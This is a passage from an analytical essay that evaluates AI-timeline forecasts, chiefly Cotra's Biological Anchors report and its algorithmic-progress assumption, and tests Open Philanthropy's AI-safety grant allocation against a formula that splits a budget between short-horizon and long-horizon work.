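This list is surely incomplete, and failed forecasts are the most likely to be missing, since people have little reason to mention them. A forecast also isn't refuted when its median date passes, because half its probability lies after that date. Still, none of the dated forecasts of human-level AI has come true on time so far. The one clear success is Kokotajlo's forecast of the steps along the way.

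Kokotajlo's success is harder to put down to luck than the table alone suggests. Detailed year-by-year scenarios are rare, as he told Collier, so he wasn't one of hundreds who tried. A story with 35 checkable parts also has many more chances to be wrong than a forecast of a single date. But a funder reading it in August 2021 had no track record to distinguish it from other confident essays on the internet.

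Amodei's case illustrates why the four questions need separate answers. His 2018 argument was right about the technology, but if Kokotajlo is correct, he was too optimistic about the date. A funder who trusted him completely would have prepared for the right technology but might have spent money too early. Bold predictions also kept failing after the surge began. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75% on a very hard exam by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%.

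Sceptics' predictions should be judged the same way. For every forecast of human-level AI that came too early, there were probably several confident dismissals that now look worse, including the prediction that larger language models would disappoint. Kokotajlo told Collier that the people who were too bullish were a small minority compared with those who had dismissed the whole subject as science fiction.

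### Was the error visible at the time?

Yudkowsky says he in effect told Cotra that neither of them knew when AI would come, that her premises were clearly false, and that, if she insisted he name a direction, her timelines were too long. On this view, an attentive reader in 2020 could have seen that Cotra's forecast was unsound without having a better one. That is a stronger position than claiming to have predicted what others didn't.

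A reviewer could have checked the first part of that at the time, and still can, because it concerns the reasoning in a published report. But a flaw in an argument for 2050 isn't enough to show whether AI will arrive earlier or later. If somebody estimates your weight from your star sign and gets 80 kilos, the method is worthless, but you still can't tell whether 80 is too high or too low. Yudkowsky needed an independent reason to expect AI earlier, which the scaling results could have supplied by mid-2020.

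Karnofsky's old forecast probably put transformative AI too late. In a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that he now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and that his old forecast might count as bad "depending on how foreseeable you thought the update was". He said he knew of very few people whose disagreement with him at the time was both specific and more accurate. He credited Kokotajlo with being more correct in one exchange, and found Yudkowsky's statements too vague to score.

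The bet with Caplan, made at even odds, doesn't help much. Yudkowsky said at the time that it wasn't very serious, and because it concerns human extinction, he can't win it through rapid progress alone. A commenter in the same discussion thought it unfair for Yudkowsky to claim that he had only ever said "I don't know", since the bet and his later remarks implied a date of around 2028 to 2030, and he had objected to long timelines far more often than to very short ones. The commenter argued that if powerful AI doesn't arrive until the late 2030s, Cotra's explicit estimate will have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's implied one.

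Yudkowsky also rejects the defence that the funders had conceded a 10% chance of early arrival. He compares them to a well-dressed expert on a ship that has struck an iceberg, who tells the passengers there is a 10% chance of sinking within the week while somebody else is shouting at them to get into the lifeboats. The analogy shows how a moderate estimate can slow people down, but its readers already know that the ship has hit an iceberg. The reviewer is still trying to determine whether the danger was visible in 2020.

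A narrower version of his case still holds, and it is serious. By mid-2020 a funder had public evidence for moving its timelines earlier, and by late 2021 it had more. A funder whose 2021 forecast rested on the same considerations as its 2016 forecast would have missed evidence that a careful person could have found.

### Grades for 2016, 2020 and 2021

The grades below apply to a competent funder with access only to public evidence.

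| Question | 2016 | Mid-2020 | Late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was fast progress possible? | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Foreseeable |
| How probable was it? | A modest chance, with little basis for more | Higher than in 2016, by an amount people could dispute | Higher again, but not clearly above half |
| When would it come? | Not foreseeable | Not foreseeable | The 2020s deserved serious weight, but no particular year did |
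| By what route? | Deep learning, but not language models | Language models as one serious candidate | Language models as the leading candidate, but not how developers would turn them into agents |

The 2016 grade for possibility is based on the surveys and Karnofsky's estimate. A funder that called transformative AI within 20 years impossible would fail, and Open Philanthropy passes. In the 2016 grade for route, nobody should lose marks for not naming language models, because the transformer didn't exist yet.

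The grades for probability are the least certain. The formal forecasts suggest that even in 2022, informed people commonly gave a specific fast outcome a 10% to 25% chance. They may all have shared a blind spot about spending, so the evidence may have supported a higher figure. Justifying a probability above half would take a much stronger case than anyone has made so far.

Critics can make their strongest case about the route to advanced AI. After GPT-3, a funder could see that safety work on language models had become more valuable without knowing when advanced AI would arrive, or even thinking it likely that language models would lead to it. A grant renewal made in late 2021 without considering language models needs explaining.

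## Finding the cause of a wrong forecast

A forecast can be wrong because something unlikely happened, because nobody yet had the fact that mattered, or because the forecaster skipped a check or reasoned badly. Only skipped checks and bad reasoning count against the forecaster. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Biological Anchors, is a good case for telling these causes apart because Cotra published her inputs and her reasons for choosing them. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet judge the report's forecast of when it will, but researchers have since measured several of the inputs.

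### How Cotra arrived at 2050

The method estimates when a training run for transformative AI will become feasible. It needs the amount of computation the run would take today, how fast that amount is falling, and how fast the computation available for a run is growing. Computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one addition. The numbers are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

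Cotra first estimated how much computation the training run would need with 2020 techniques. She used six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". Three are based on a hypothetical neural network on the scale of the human brain and differ in its *horizon*, roughly how far ahead it has to learn to plan.

| Anchor | Basis | FLOP needed in 2020 (median) | Time for the need to halve | Largest reduction by 2100 |
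|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes as a person grows up | 10^28 | 3.5 years | About 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network planning over seconds | 10^31 | 3 years | About 100-fold |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | About 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network planning over weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | About 1,000-fold |
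| Long horizon | Brain-scale network planning over years | 10^38 | 2 years | About 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | What all animal brains computed over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 2 years | About 100,000-fold |

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the resulting median as about 10^35 FLOP. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude less.

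Cotra then estimated how much computation a developer could afford. Hadshar lists the main assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, spending would then double every two to two and a half years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Meanwhile, better methods (algorithmic progress) would reduce the computation needed for the same result, at the rates in the table.

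For each future year, the model gives the probability that the affordable amount covers the needed amount. Cotra's best guesses produced 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she gave 2050 as her overall median. She also published a cautious and an aggressive version. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability by 2036 was 2% in the cautious version, 18% with her best guesses and 45% in the aggressive version.

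### How large the error was

Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten traces the miss to *effective compute*, the amount of physical computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. By the review's account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. To find how long the gap takes to close, divide 12 by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth:

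- 3.6-fold growth: 12 / 0.556 = about 22 years, or 2042
- 10.7-fold growth: 12 / 1.029 = about 12 years, or 2032

This simplifies the model a great deal. Cotra spread the requirement over many orders of magnitude and let growth slow down over time.

The 3.6 also looks like a mistake. Elsewhere in the same essay, it is Epoch AI's measure of yearly growth in physical computation alone, and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms raises the total to 10.7. Alexander took the comparison from Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which puts the assumed growth in Tom Davidson's later version of the model at about 2.5-fold a year. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.1 and 2.6. At 2.5-fold growth, the gap takes 30 years to close, which gives 2050, Cotra's median. A reviewer should therefore compare 10.7 with about 2.5, which makes the error closer to 18 years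 than 10.

Alexander blames the wrong forecast on its assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch measured about 200%. The next table corrects one rate at a time. Its second row uses the unadjusted rate from the paper Cotra mainly relied on.

| Physical growth a year | Algorithmic growth a year | Combined | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
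| 1.92 | 1.30 | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| 1.92 | 1.68 | 3.2 | 24 | 2044 |
| 1.92 | 3.00 | 5.8 | 16 | 2036 |
| 3.60 | 1.30 | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| 3.60 | 3.00 | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

On these figures, algorithms account for only a little over half of the error. But assuming steady growth of 1.92 is unfair to Cotra, because she forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025, which implied very fast growth up to that year. (Crox cites an Epoch estimate of only $400 million for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model of early 2025.) Her forecast of physical computation was closer to the truth than the table implies, so Alexander is probably right that algorithms caused most of the error.

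This arithmetic is also why the strangest parts of the report did little damage to the forecast. If Cotra had overestimated the requirement tenfold, the date would have moved by only two and a half years. But an error in a yearly rate compounds, so confusing 3.0 with 1.3 multiplies the error by 2.3 every year, or more than 20,000-fold after twelve years.

Correcting the rate alone might not have been enough. Cotra allowed the medium-horizon requirement to fall about 1,000-fold at most, and at threefold gains a year it would reach that limit in a little over six years, so she would have had to raise the limit as well.

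Davidson's 2023 revision added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Alexander says the revision moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while Crox gives the original date of Davidson's model as about 2040. Crox then used Epoch's growth figures in the model, which moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the estimated compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Together, the two changes moved the date to around 2030.

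Crox calls the first change uncontroversial and the second debatable. The growth rates explain about half of the shift. The rest depends on whether the estimated requirement was too high, which nobody can settle until someone builds such a system. Alexander's review makes the growth rates seem to explain the whole shift, because it reports only the 2030 date and credits it to Epoch's numbers.

### What Cotra said about the weak input

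Cotra had identified this weakness herself, writing that she had done very little research into algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any of the model's other three components. When she shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many inputs weren't pinned down well and asked people not to circulate the key graphs without the report.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown about image classifiers, programs that label pictures. They retrained six leading models dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 68% a year.

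Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. She argued that researchers cannot yet aim directly at transformative AI as they can at an image benchmark, and that it may also require progress on several separate problems. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

So she hid nothing, but she may still have made the estimate carelessly, and a reviewer has to ask how much better it could have been.

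### What another month could have found

Cotra had not done a systematic literature search. She knew of one other study, by Grace in 2013, but had not examined it in detail and relied on safety researcher Paul Christiano's recollection that its six fields showed halving times of 13 to 36 months. Hernandez and Brown also reported a halving time of 13 months for a type of optimisation software. A month of reading would have confirmed that most of the available evidence showed faster halving than she assumed. Using the unadjusted halving time of 16 months moves the forecast date from 2050 to 2044, about a third of the way to 2032.

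Another easy check, already possible in 2020, would have been to compare old and new chess programs. Christiano made this comparison in a comment from the December 2021 debate, preserved under the heading *Bio Anchors* in an archive of Alexander's essays. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, but old software could hardly reach the standard of 2015 however much computation it had. Measured progress in algorithms therefore depends heavily on how demanding the target is, and Cotra's source had used an easy one, the accuracy of a 2012 program. The chess result would have been a good reason to allow for much faster progress, though not to expect any particular rate.

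An experiment with small language models might have misled her. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that all the improvements its researchers tested together produced only about an eightfold gain at very small scale. At 2023 scale, the switch from an older network design to the transformer accounted for 72% of the gains, measured logarithmically. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind researchers did not publish until 2022. A careful experimenter with a modest budget in 2020 could have taken small-scale results as confirmation that 30% a year was about right.

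Even an optimist of the period guessed too low. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post written when GPT-3 was the largest model of its kind, took the 16-month rate at face value and guessed that algorithms would improve 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030. Over a decade, Cotra's 30% a year compounds to 14-fold and a tripling every year to 59,000-fold. The post's author later added a note saying they felt less optimistic.

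The estimates of faster progress came later. In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated a halving time of nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of about eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, cites two other similar estimates, of 6 and 7.5 months.

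The yardstick is less exact than that agreement suggests. The preprint by Ho and colleagues gave a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, but the published version gave a 90% range of about 2 to 22 months. The wider range includes the 16 months Cotra started from and ends just below her fastest figure, two years.

A competent forecaster in 2020 could therefore have avoided perhaps a third of the error and assigned a much higher probability to fast progress, but could not have foreseen the tripling itself.

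### Which critics found the fault

Yudkowsky's critique appeared in December 2021, fifteen months after the draft. He argued that the brain's computation is not a useful guide to how much a machine will need, and that new paradigms, not steady improvement, would decide the date. He noted, for example, that the model implied algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, someone could have matched the AI of 2021 using techniques from before deep learning and 50 times the computation, which he found absurd.

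That example targeted the right input. But Yudkowsky thought the whole method was hopeless and expected the missing progress to come from a new paradigm. Alexander thinks no such paradigm has appeared. He agrees with Yudkowsky about the direction of the error but attributes it to deep learning itself producing results quickly.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly repackaged one assumption, that computers would keep getting cheaper. That assumption was not what made the forecast wrong. But nostalgebraist also noted in passing that Cotra had spent very little time on the forecast of algorithmic progress and had based it on one paper about image classifiers. Anyone at Open Philanthropy could have raised this second point in September 2020, because the report's text was enough to see it.

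Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, came closest in October 2022. He said algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that her model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs that should have been distributions. He had two more years of data than Cotra, but only the first criticism depended on it. Kokotajlo also came close in a comment on Cotra's draft, which he called the best thing anyone had written on timelines. He worried that the compute requirement would fall faster than she projected.

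A reply to Alexander, published three days after his review, rejected his partial defence. It accepted that rough guesses can combine into a decent answer. For example, five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically produce a total error of about 4.6-fold. But the rule fails if one guess has no connection to reality, and the reply cited the evolution anchor as proof that Cotra's process had lost that connection, since nematode worms supply over 90% of the computation that anchor counts. Alexander argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The reply compared this to an economist averaging in the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens.

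The worms may well be a flaw in the reasoning that a critic could have spotted in 2020. But if Alexander is right that dropping the anchor hardly moves the date, they did not cause the error. The reply also argued that letting models work longer on each answer, a method that spread from 2024, was the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considers it too small to count. The reply concluded that Cotra had been wrong and Yudkowsky right, which judges them by outcome before transformative AI has arrived.

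### Did the answer come first?

A commenter on Alexander's review raised the more troubling possibility that social pressure had more or less fixed a respectable date in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep that date if she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

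The evidence that Cotra adjusted her forecast to fit the opinion around her is thin. In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040, in the same direction as that opinion, and she attributed the change more to reflection and conversation than to events. Alexander replied to a commenter that she had little freedom in choosing the algorithmic rate, because only one usable study existed. The commenter answered that she had plenty of other things to adjust, since her 2022 update contained about five other changes that shortened the timeline. Both points are fair, but they don't show whether she made any of those choices to reach a particular answer.

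Yudkowsky voiced a related suspicion in 2021 by citing Platt's law, the observation that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's headline date was 32 years away. But Hans Moravec in 1988 and Ray Kurzweil in 2001 each predicted a date 22 years ahead, so the law is loose enough to fit many honest forecasts.

Kokotajlo recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose an answer and then look for inputs that produce it, while Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Under either interpretation, the framework could produce medians other than 2050.

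Early drafts would be better evidence than any of this. Someone who saw Cotra present the work in February 2020 remembered a differently shaped distribution, and Cotra explained that her lifetime anchor had used a much simpler assumption at the time. A reviewer could ask for the February version. The suspicion would be somewhat stronger if the inputs had changed a lot while the median stayed near 2050, and much weaker if the median had moved with the inputs.

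### A checklist for wrong forecasts

1. Did the forecaster disclose the uncertainty, and did anyone act on it? Cotra did disclose it. The report was still a draft when AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) interviewed her that May, and her revised median came only in August 2022. Once a forecaster has named the weakest input, an organisation that relies on the forecast shares the responsibility for improving it.

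2. Which cheap checks did the forecaster skip? Count only those that were possible at the time and could have changed the answer. Reading Grace's study and comparing chess programs both qualify. Measuring progress across 200 language models doesn't, because it was a research project in its own right.

3. Do the errors all point the same way? Hadshar lists three hardware corrections from Cotra's 2022 update. Newer chips were two to three times more powerful than the one she had used, big companies paid two to three times less, and they used about half of their chips' capacity, not a third. Together these had made computation look 6 to 14 times too expensive. Her spending forecast for 2025 erred in the opposite direction. Three independent errors will share a direction a quarter of the time by chance, so a pattern like this justifies asking for the drafts but not a verdict of bias.

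4. Did single numbers replace distributions? Suppose Cotra had given the algorithmic rate a 50% chance of being 1.3, a 25% chance of 1.68 and a 25% chance of 3.0. By the simple arithmetic above, the median would have moved only a few years, but the forecast would have included a one-in-four chance of 2036. A single rate of 1.3 hides that possibility, and it is the one a funder most needs to prepare for.

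5. Would the fault still look like a fault if AI had stalled? Relying on one paper and a fixed rate would. Slowing the rate down would probably have looked prudent, so a reviewer who condemns it has to show that Cotra's argument for it was weak in 2020.

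## Testing whether the spending fitted the stated probabilities

A funder's spending can be sensible even if its forecast is wrong. For example, a funder that expects transformative AI around 2050 but also prepares for 2030 can have a sensible portfolio if AI arrives early. Another funder can correctly expect transformative AI in 2030 and still spend badly, for example on a new university department whose first graduates will finish in 2032.

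The errors in Cotra's report are not enough to show whether Open Philanthropy funded the wrong work, because that depends on the probability it gave to transformative AI arriving early and on how much good it thought money could do in that case.

### The December 2025 exchange

Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of poor forecasting and said that two beliefs had controlled its funding: that the median date for very powerful AI was at least 30 years away, and that the chance of AI "ruin", roughly human extinction, was 10% or less. He asked for evidence that people who expected such AI sooner or thought ruin more likely had directed substantial sums before ChatGPT appeared, not just that the organisation had let them argue their case. He isn't a neutral observer, because he co-founded MIRI, which received Open Philanthropy grants.

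In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky distinguished good predictions from good decisions. A trader has to decide whether to buy a share and how to limit possible losses, but doesn't need to know the probability of every future price. Karnofsky said he had often tried to do only as much forecasting as a good decision required. He also thought that doing what the people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more alignment research (on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and less policy work. Some treated the amount of money given away as a target in itself.

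Karnofsky oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, so he was defending his own decisions. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. His distinction is sound, but his example about policy may partly reflect hindsight, because governments became much more interested in AI after ChatGPT. A reviewer would need to ask whether policy work already looked like the better choice in 2019.

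Rohin Shah, now at Google DeepMind, was the commenter from the Berkeley centre who accepted Yudkowsky's summary of Open Philanthropy's timelines. Open Philanthropy funded the centre while he worked there. Shah also accepted the 10% figure for ruin, but he thought these beliefs had little effect on Open Philanthropy's technical grants, because people nearly always want to act on the early and dangerous scenarios, which are easier to influence.

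Buck Shlegeris made a stronger claim. He runs Redwood Research, a safety group that Open Philanthropy has funded, and he used to work at MIRI. He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two figures. He said staff would have chosen a very different portfolio if they had simply done whatever was best assuming that AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10%.

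Shlegeris cited as evidence Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% estimate had raised the priority of the whole cause. That supports the claim that early arrival affected how much attention AI received, but it doesn't show that early arrival determined which AI projects got money.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that when a funder tells applicants that AI is probably many years off but asks for some papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good, because the funder selects people who share its outlook and researchers know who pays them. He suspected that even the superforecasters, who had given low odds in their tournament to AI progress that soon followed, had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear.

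A commenter answered that the superforecasters had been much more sceptical than Open Philanthropy's staff. In 2022 they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had publicly forecast a $1 billion run by 2025. The commenter argued that forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy should have predicted faster progress. Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might have signalled that it wanted disagreement in favour of longer timelines, but conceded that he should give somewhat more weight to the possibility that the forecasters were honest and wrong.

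Shah had also seen Open Philanthropy try to prevent this kind of influence. While he was at the Berkeley centre, someone from the funder refused to tell the researchers its view on a question for fear that they would adopt it. He acknowledged that grantees might have conformed anyway. Cotton-Barratt, another participant, saw the published reports as earnest attempts to work things out in public. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest but thought the staff had not realised how hard it is to stop what pleases funders and friends from influencing one's beliefs.

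Almost everything in this exchange is recollection by people with a stake in the answer. The grants themselves offer another way to test it.

### A formula for dividing the money

Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget between short-horizon and long-horizon work. For simplicity, assume that short-horizon work helps only if transformative AI arrives early, and long-horizon work helps only if it arrives late.

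- *s* is the share of the budget for short-horizon work, which leaves 1 − *s* for long-horizon work.
- *p* is the probability of early arrival that the funder could justify on the decision date.
- *a* is the leverage of short-horizon work if AI arrives early.
- *b* is the leverage of long-horizon work if AI arrives late.

The two leverages measure how much good the same amount of money would do in each case. If *a* is three times *b*, a dollar does three times as much good in the early case, provided both kinds of work have received equal funding.

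Extra money usually does less good as a project grows. People often model this with *logarithmic returns*, where each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to expect this when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If the solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same chance of success.

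With logarithmic returns, the expected value of the portfolio is *pa* ln(*s*) + (1 − *p*)*b* ln(1 − *s*), plus a constant that depends on the size of the budget. Here ln is the natural logarithm. A little extra money adds value at a rate of *pa*/*s* in short-horizon work and (1 − *p*)*b*/(1 − *s*) in long-horizon work. If one rate is higher, the funder should move money there until they are equal:

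*pa* / *s* = (1 − *p*)*b* / (1 − *s*)

*pa*(1 − *s*) = (1 − *p*)*bs*

*s* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

| Chance of early arrival (*p*) | Leverage in the early case compared with the late case (*a*/*b*) | Best short-horizon share (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | 10% |
| 10% | 3 times | 25% |
| 10% | 10 times | 53% |
| 50% | 3 times | 75% |
| 100% | Any | 100% |

If returns were constant, as in the opening example of a single dollar, tenfold leverage would justify spending the whole budget on short-horizon work. Diminishing returns make it sensible to split the budget.

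The formula doesn't use the median date. Two funders who both give a 10% chance of AI by 2036 and agree about leverage should divide their money in the same way, even if one's median is 2050 and the other's is 2100. Showing that a funder's median was too late therefore isn't enough to show that its portfolio was wrong.

The last row of the table shows a mistake reviewers could easily make. A reviewer who sets *p* at 100% because early arrival now looks likely has built hindsight into the formula, so every dollar of long-horizon work will count as waste. A justified revision has a much smaller effect. Raising *p* from 25% to 34%, as in the earlier example of learning from an outcome, increases the best share at threefold leverage from 50% to 61%.

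If AI had stalled, people would have been just as tempted to make the opposite mistake. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that when AI doesn't arrive early, people tend to think the probability was effectively zero all along, rather than just low. He thought the fear of looking foolish afterward probably discouraged researchers from preparing for early AI.

Small departures from the best share do little harm in this model. If the best share for short-horizon work is 25%, spending 20% on it is as bad as losing less than 1% of the budget. Spending 10% is as bad as losing 9% of the budget, and spending 1% is as bad as losing 45%. It would be silly to condemn a funder for being off by five percentage points, especially as nobody can measure leverage that precisely.

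### What people thought about leverage at the time

Advice from before the grants was mixed. In a 2014 essay on when to do different kinds of work against existential risk, Ord described people as nearsighted about distant problems. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it was irrelevant, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord would blame that person for taking a risk they could have avoided by waiting, but not for failing to know everything.

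Ord thought human-level AI was probably decades away, so specific research might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work to expand the field or improve its direction might be worth ten times as much. A funder who followed this advice in 2016 would have spent heavily on field-building.

Ord later added a note giving Cotton-Barratt's opposing argument that if AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each contribution matters more. This is the main argument for higher leverage in the early case, and it doesn't depend on AI having advanced quickly.

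Cotton-Barratt tried to put numbers on it using estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. The median estimates were that:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later.
- Researchers could aim their work 1.5 times as well at the nearer problem.
- The later problem would eventually receive ten times as many resources.

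Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra dollar of direct research was worth about three times as much if spent preparing for early AI rather than later AI. On these figures, a small funder should have put everything into preparing for early AI until the total expected effort on it had more than tripled.

But early research can also attract more researchers. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that each field would keep growing in proportion to the work already done in it. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work so far. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes an extra dollar about 1.5 times as valuable if spent on the later problem.

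This second result agrees with the formula above when leverage is equal. A ratio of 0.22 means that, if AI comes within 70 years, the chance that it comes soon is about 18%, so the best share is also about 18%. The nearer problem's share was already about 25%. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, so a funder in 2015 could find respectable support for almost any short-horizon share above 18%.

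Researchers still disagree about whether work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord accepted that such work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society will be least ready. But Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that longer timelines give people time to build up money, staff and understanding. They also give institutions more time to deal with dangers other than an AI takeover, such as a small group seizing power. How well institutions deal with those dangers affects, on its account, how much good comes of preventing a takeover.

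Forethought estimates that the future would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if that happened by 2027, assuming people avoid a takeover in both cases. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Experienced researchers who can start immediately might manage the larger reduction. Funders probably can't, according to the essay, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well.

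These estimates are rough guesses from 2026, so they can't count against a grant made in 2017. They do weaken Shah's and Shlegeris's assumption that early scenarios are simply easier to influence, which may be true for a researcher but not for the foundation paying the researcher's salary.

### Work that pays off in both cases

Defenders can object that the formula leaves out most of what Open Philanthropy funded. In the earlier sorting, 57% of the money went to fellowships, policy institutes and other work useful in both cases.

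The formula can also include work useful in both cases. Let *c* be that work's average leverage across the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. If it also has logarithmic returns, the best budget divides money among short-horizon work, long-horizon work and work useful in both cases in the ratio *pa* : (1 − *p*)*b* : *c*. Changing *c* changes how much money is left for the first two, but not how the funder should divide it between them. A reviewer can therefore set aside the work useful in both cases and test how the rest of the money was divided.

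Otherwise a funder could escape the test by describing everything as useful in both cases. Suppose *p* is 10%, *b* is 1 and *a* is 3. The 57% share is then right if *c* is about 1.6. A dollar for a fellowship or policy institute would have to do more good on average than specialised long-horizon work does in the late case, but about half as much as specialised short-horizon work does in the early case. That isn't absurd, but the funder should be able to explain why it believed something similar.

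Field-building loses little of its value to the chance that AI will arrive first. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord considers writing a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. If Karnofsky's 2016 minimum of 10% within 20 years was about right, a project that needed the full 20 years would have kept 90%. In 2016, the possibility of much greater leverage was a stronger argument for short-horizon work than the claim that long-horizon work would probably come too late.

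### Comparing the grants with the formula

The sorting left $33.1 million for short-horizon work and $12.1 million for long-horizon work, so 73% of the specialised money was short-horizon. Instead of guessing at leverage and calculating the ideal share, a reviewer can take the actual share and calculate the leverage that would justify it:

*a*/*b* = (*s* / (1 − *s*)) × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)

The next table does this for two values of *p*. The lower is Karnofsky's minimum for 2036. The higher is based on MacAskill's recollection, in the exchange with Yudkowsky, that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff expected AI in 10 to 20 years. A ratio below 1 means the split makes sense only if money had less leverage in the early case.

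| How the reviewer sorts the grants | Short-horizon share of specialised money | Leverage ratio needed at *p* = 10% | Leverage ratio needed at *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sorting | 73% | 25 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI becomes useful in both | 20% | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| CSET becomes short-horizon | 88% | 66 | 7.3 |
| CSET becomes long-horizon | 33% | 4.4 | 0.49 |
| MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants become useful in both | 90% | 79 | 8.8 |
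| OpenAI becomes useful in both and CSET becomes long-horizon | 4% | 0.42 | 0.05 |

On the first sorting, Open Philanthropy spent far more on preparing for early AI than a 10% chance would normally justify. The 10% was only a minimum, so it may have privately thought early arrival more likely. Or the size of the OpenAI grant may have had more to do with the unusual offer of a board seat. Either way, this row does little to support the claim that long timelines kept money away from short-horizon work.

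If the OpenAI partnership counts as useful in both cases, the short-horizon share falls to 20%. That fits a 10% chance of early arrival if funding had a little more than twice as much leverage in early scenarios. It fits a 50% chance only if the funder thought early scenarios were about four times harder to influence, which is the opposite of what Shah and Shlegeris described.

If Open Philanthropy's staff privately expected AI much sooner than Cotra did, as a popular defence claims, their spending has to meet a higher standard. A portfolio that was reasonable for people who gave early arrival a 10% chance may be inconsistent with a belief that the chance was 50%.

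The test is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because all of the long-horizon money in this sample went to his institute, MIRI. A critic who says that Open Philanthropy paid for too much slow work is therefore mainly criticising its grants to MIRI. Yudkowsky might reply that the "long-horizon" label is wrong because MIRI's researchers didn't expect to have decades. If he is right, the row that relabels MIRI's later grants is more accurate, and the portfolio leans even further towards early arrival.

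Shlegeris's claim that most of the money targeted early or dangerous scenarios is plausible but unproven. Short-horizon grants made up only 31% of the total. For spending aimed at early arrival to reach half, about a third of the money that was useful for both early and late arrival must also have been meant mainly for early arrival. The grant to CSET made up most of the money useful for both, so its internal memo could largely settle the question of timelines. Judging whether the money targeted dangerous scenarios would require separate evidence.

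Some grant amounts may have had little to do with timing or leverage. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and had chosen the lower figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. A reviewer who infers beliefs about timelines from every grant amount could therefore attribute to funders beliefs they didn't hold.

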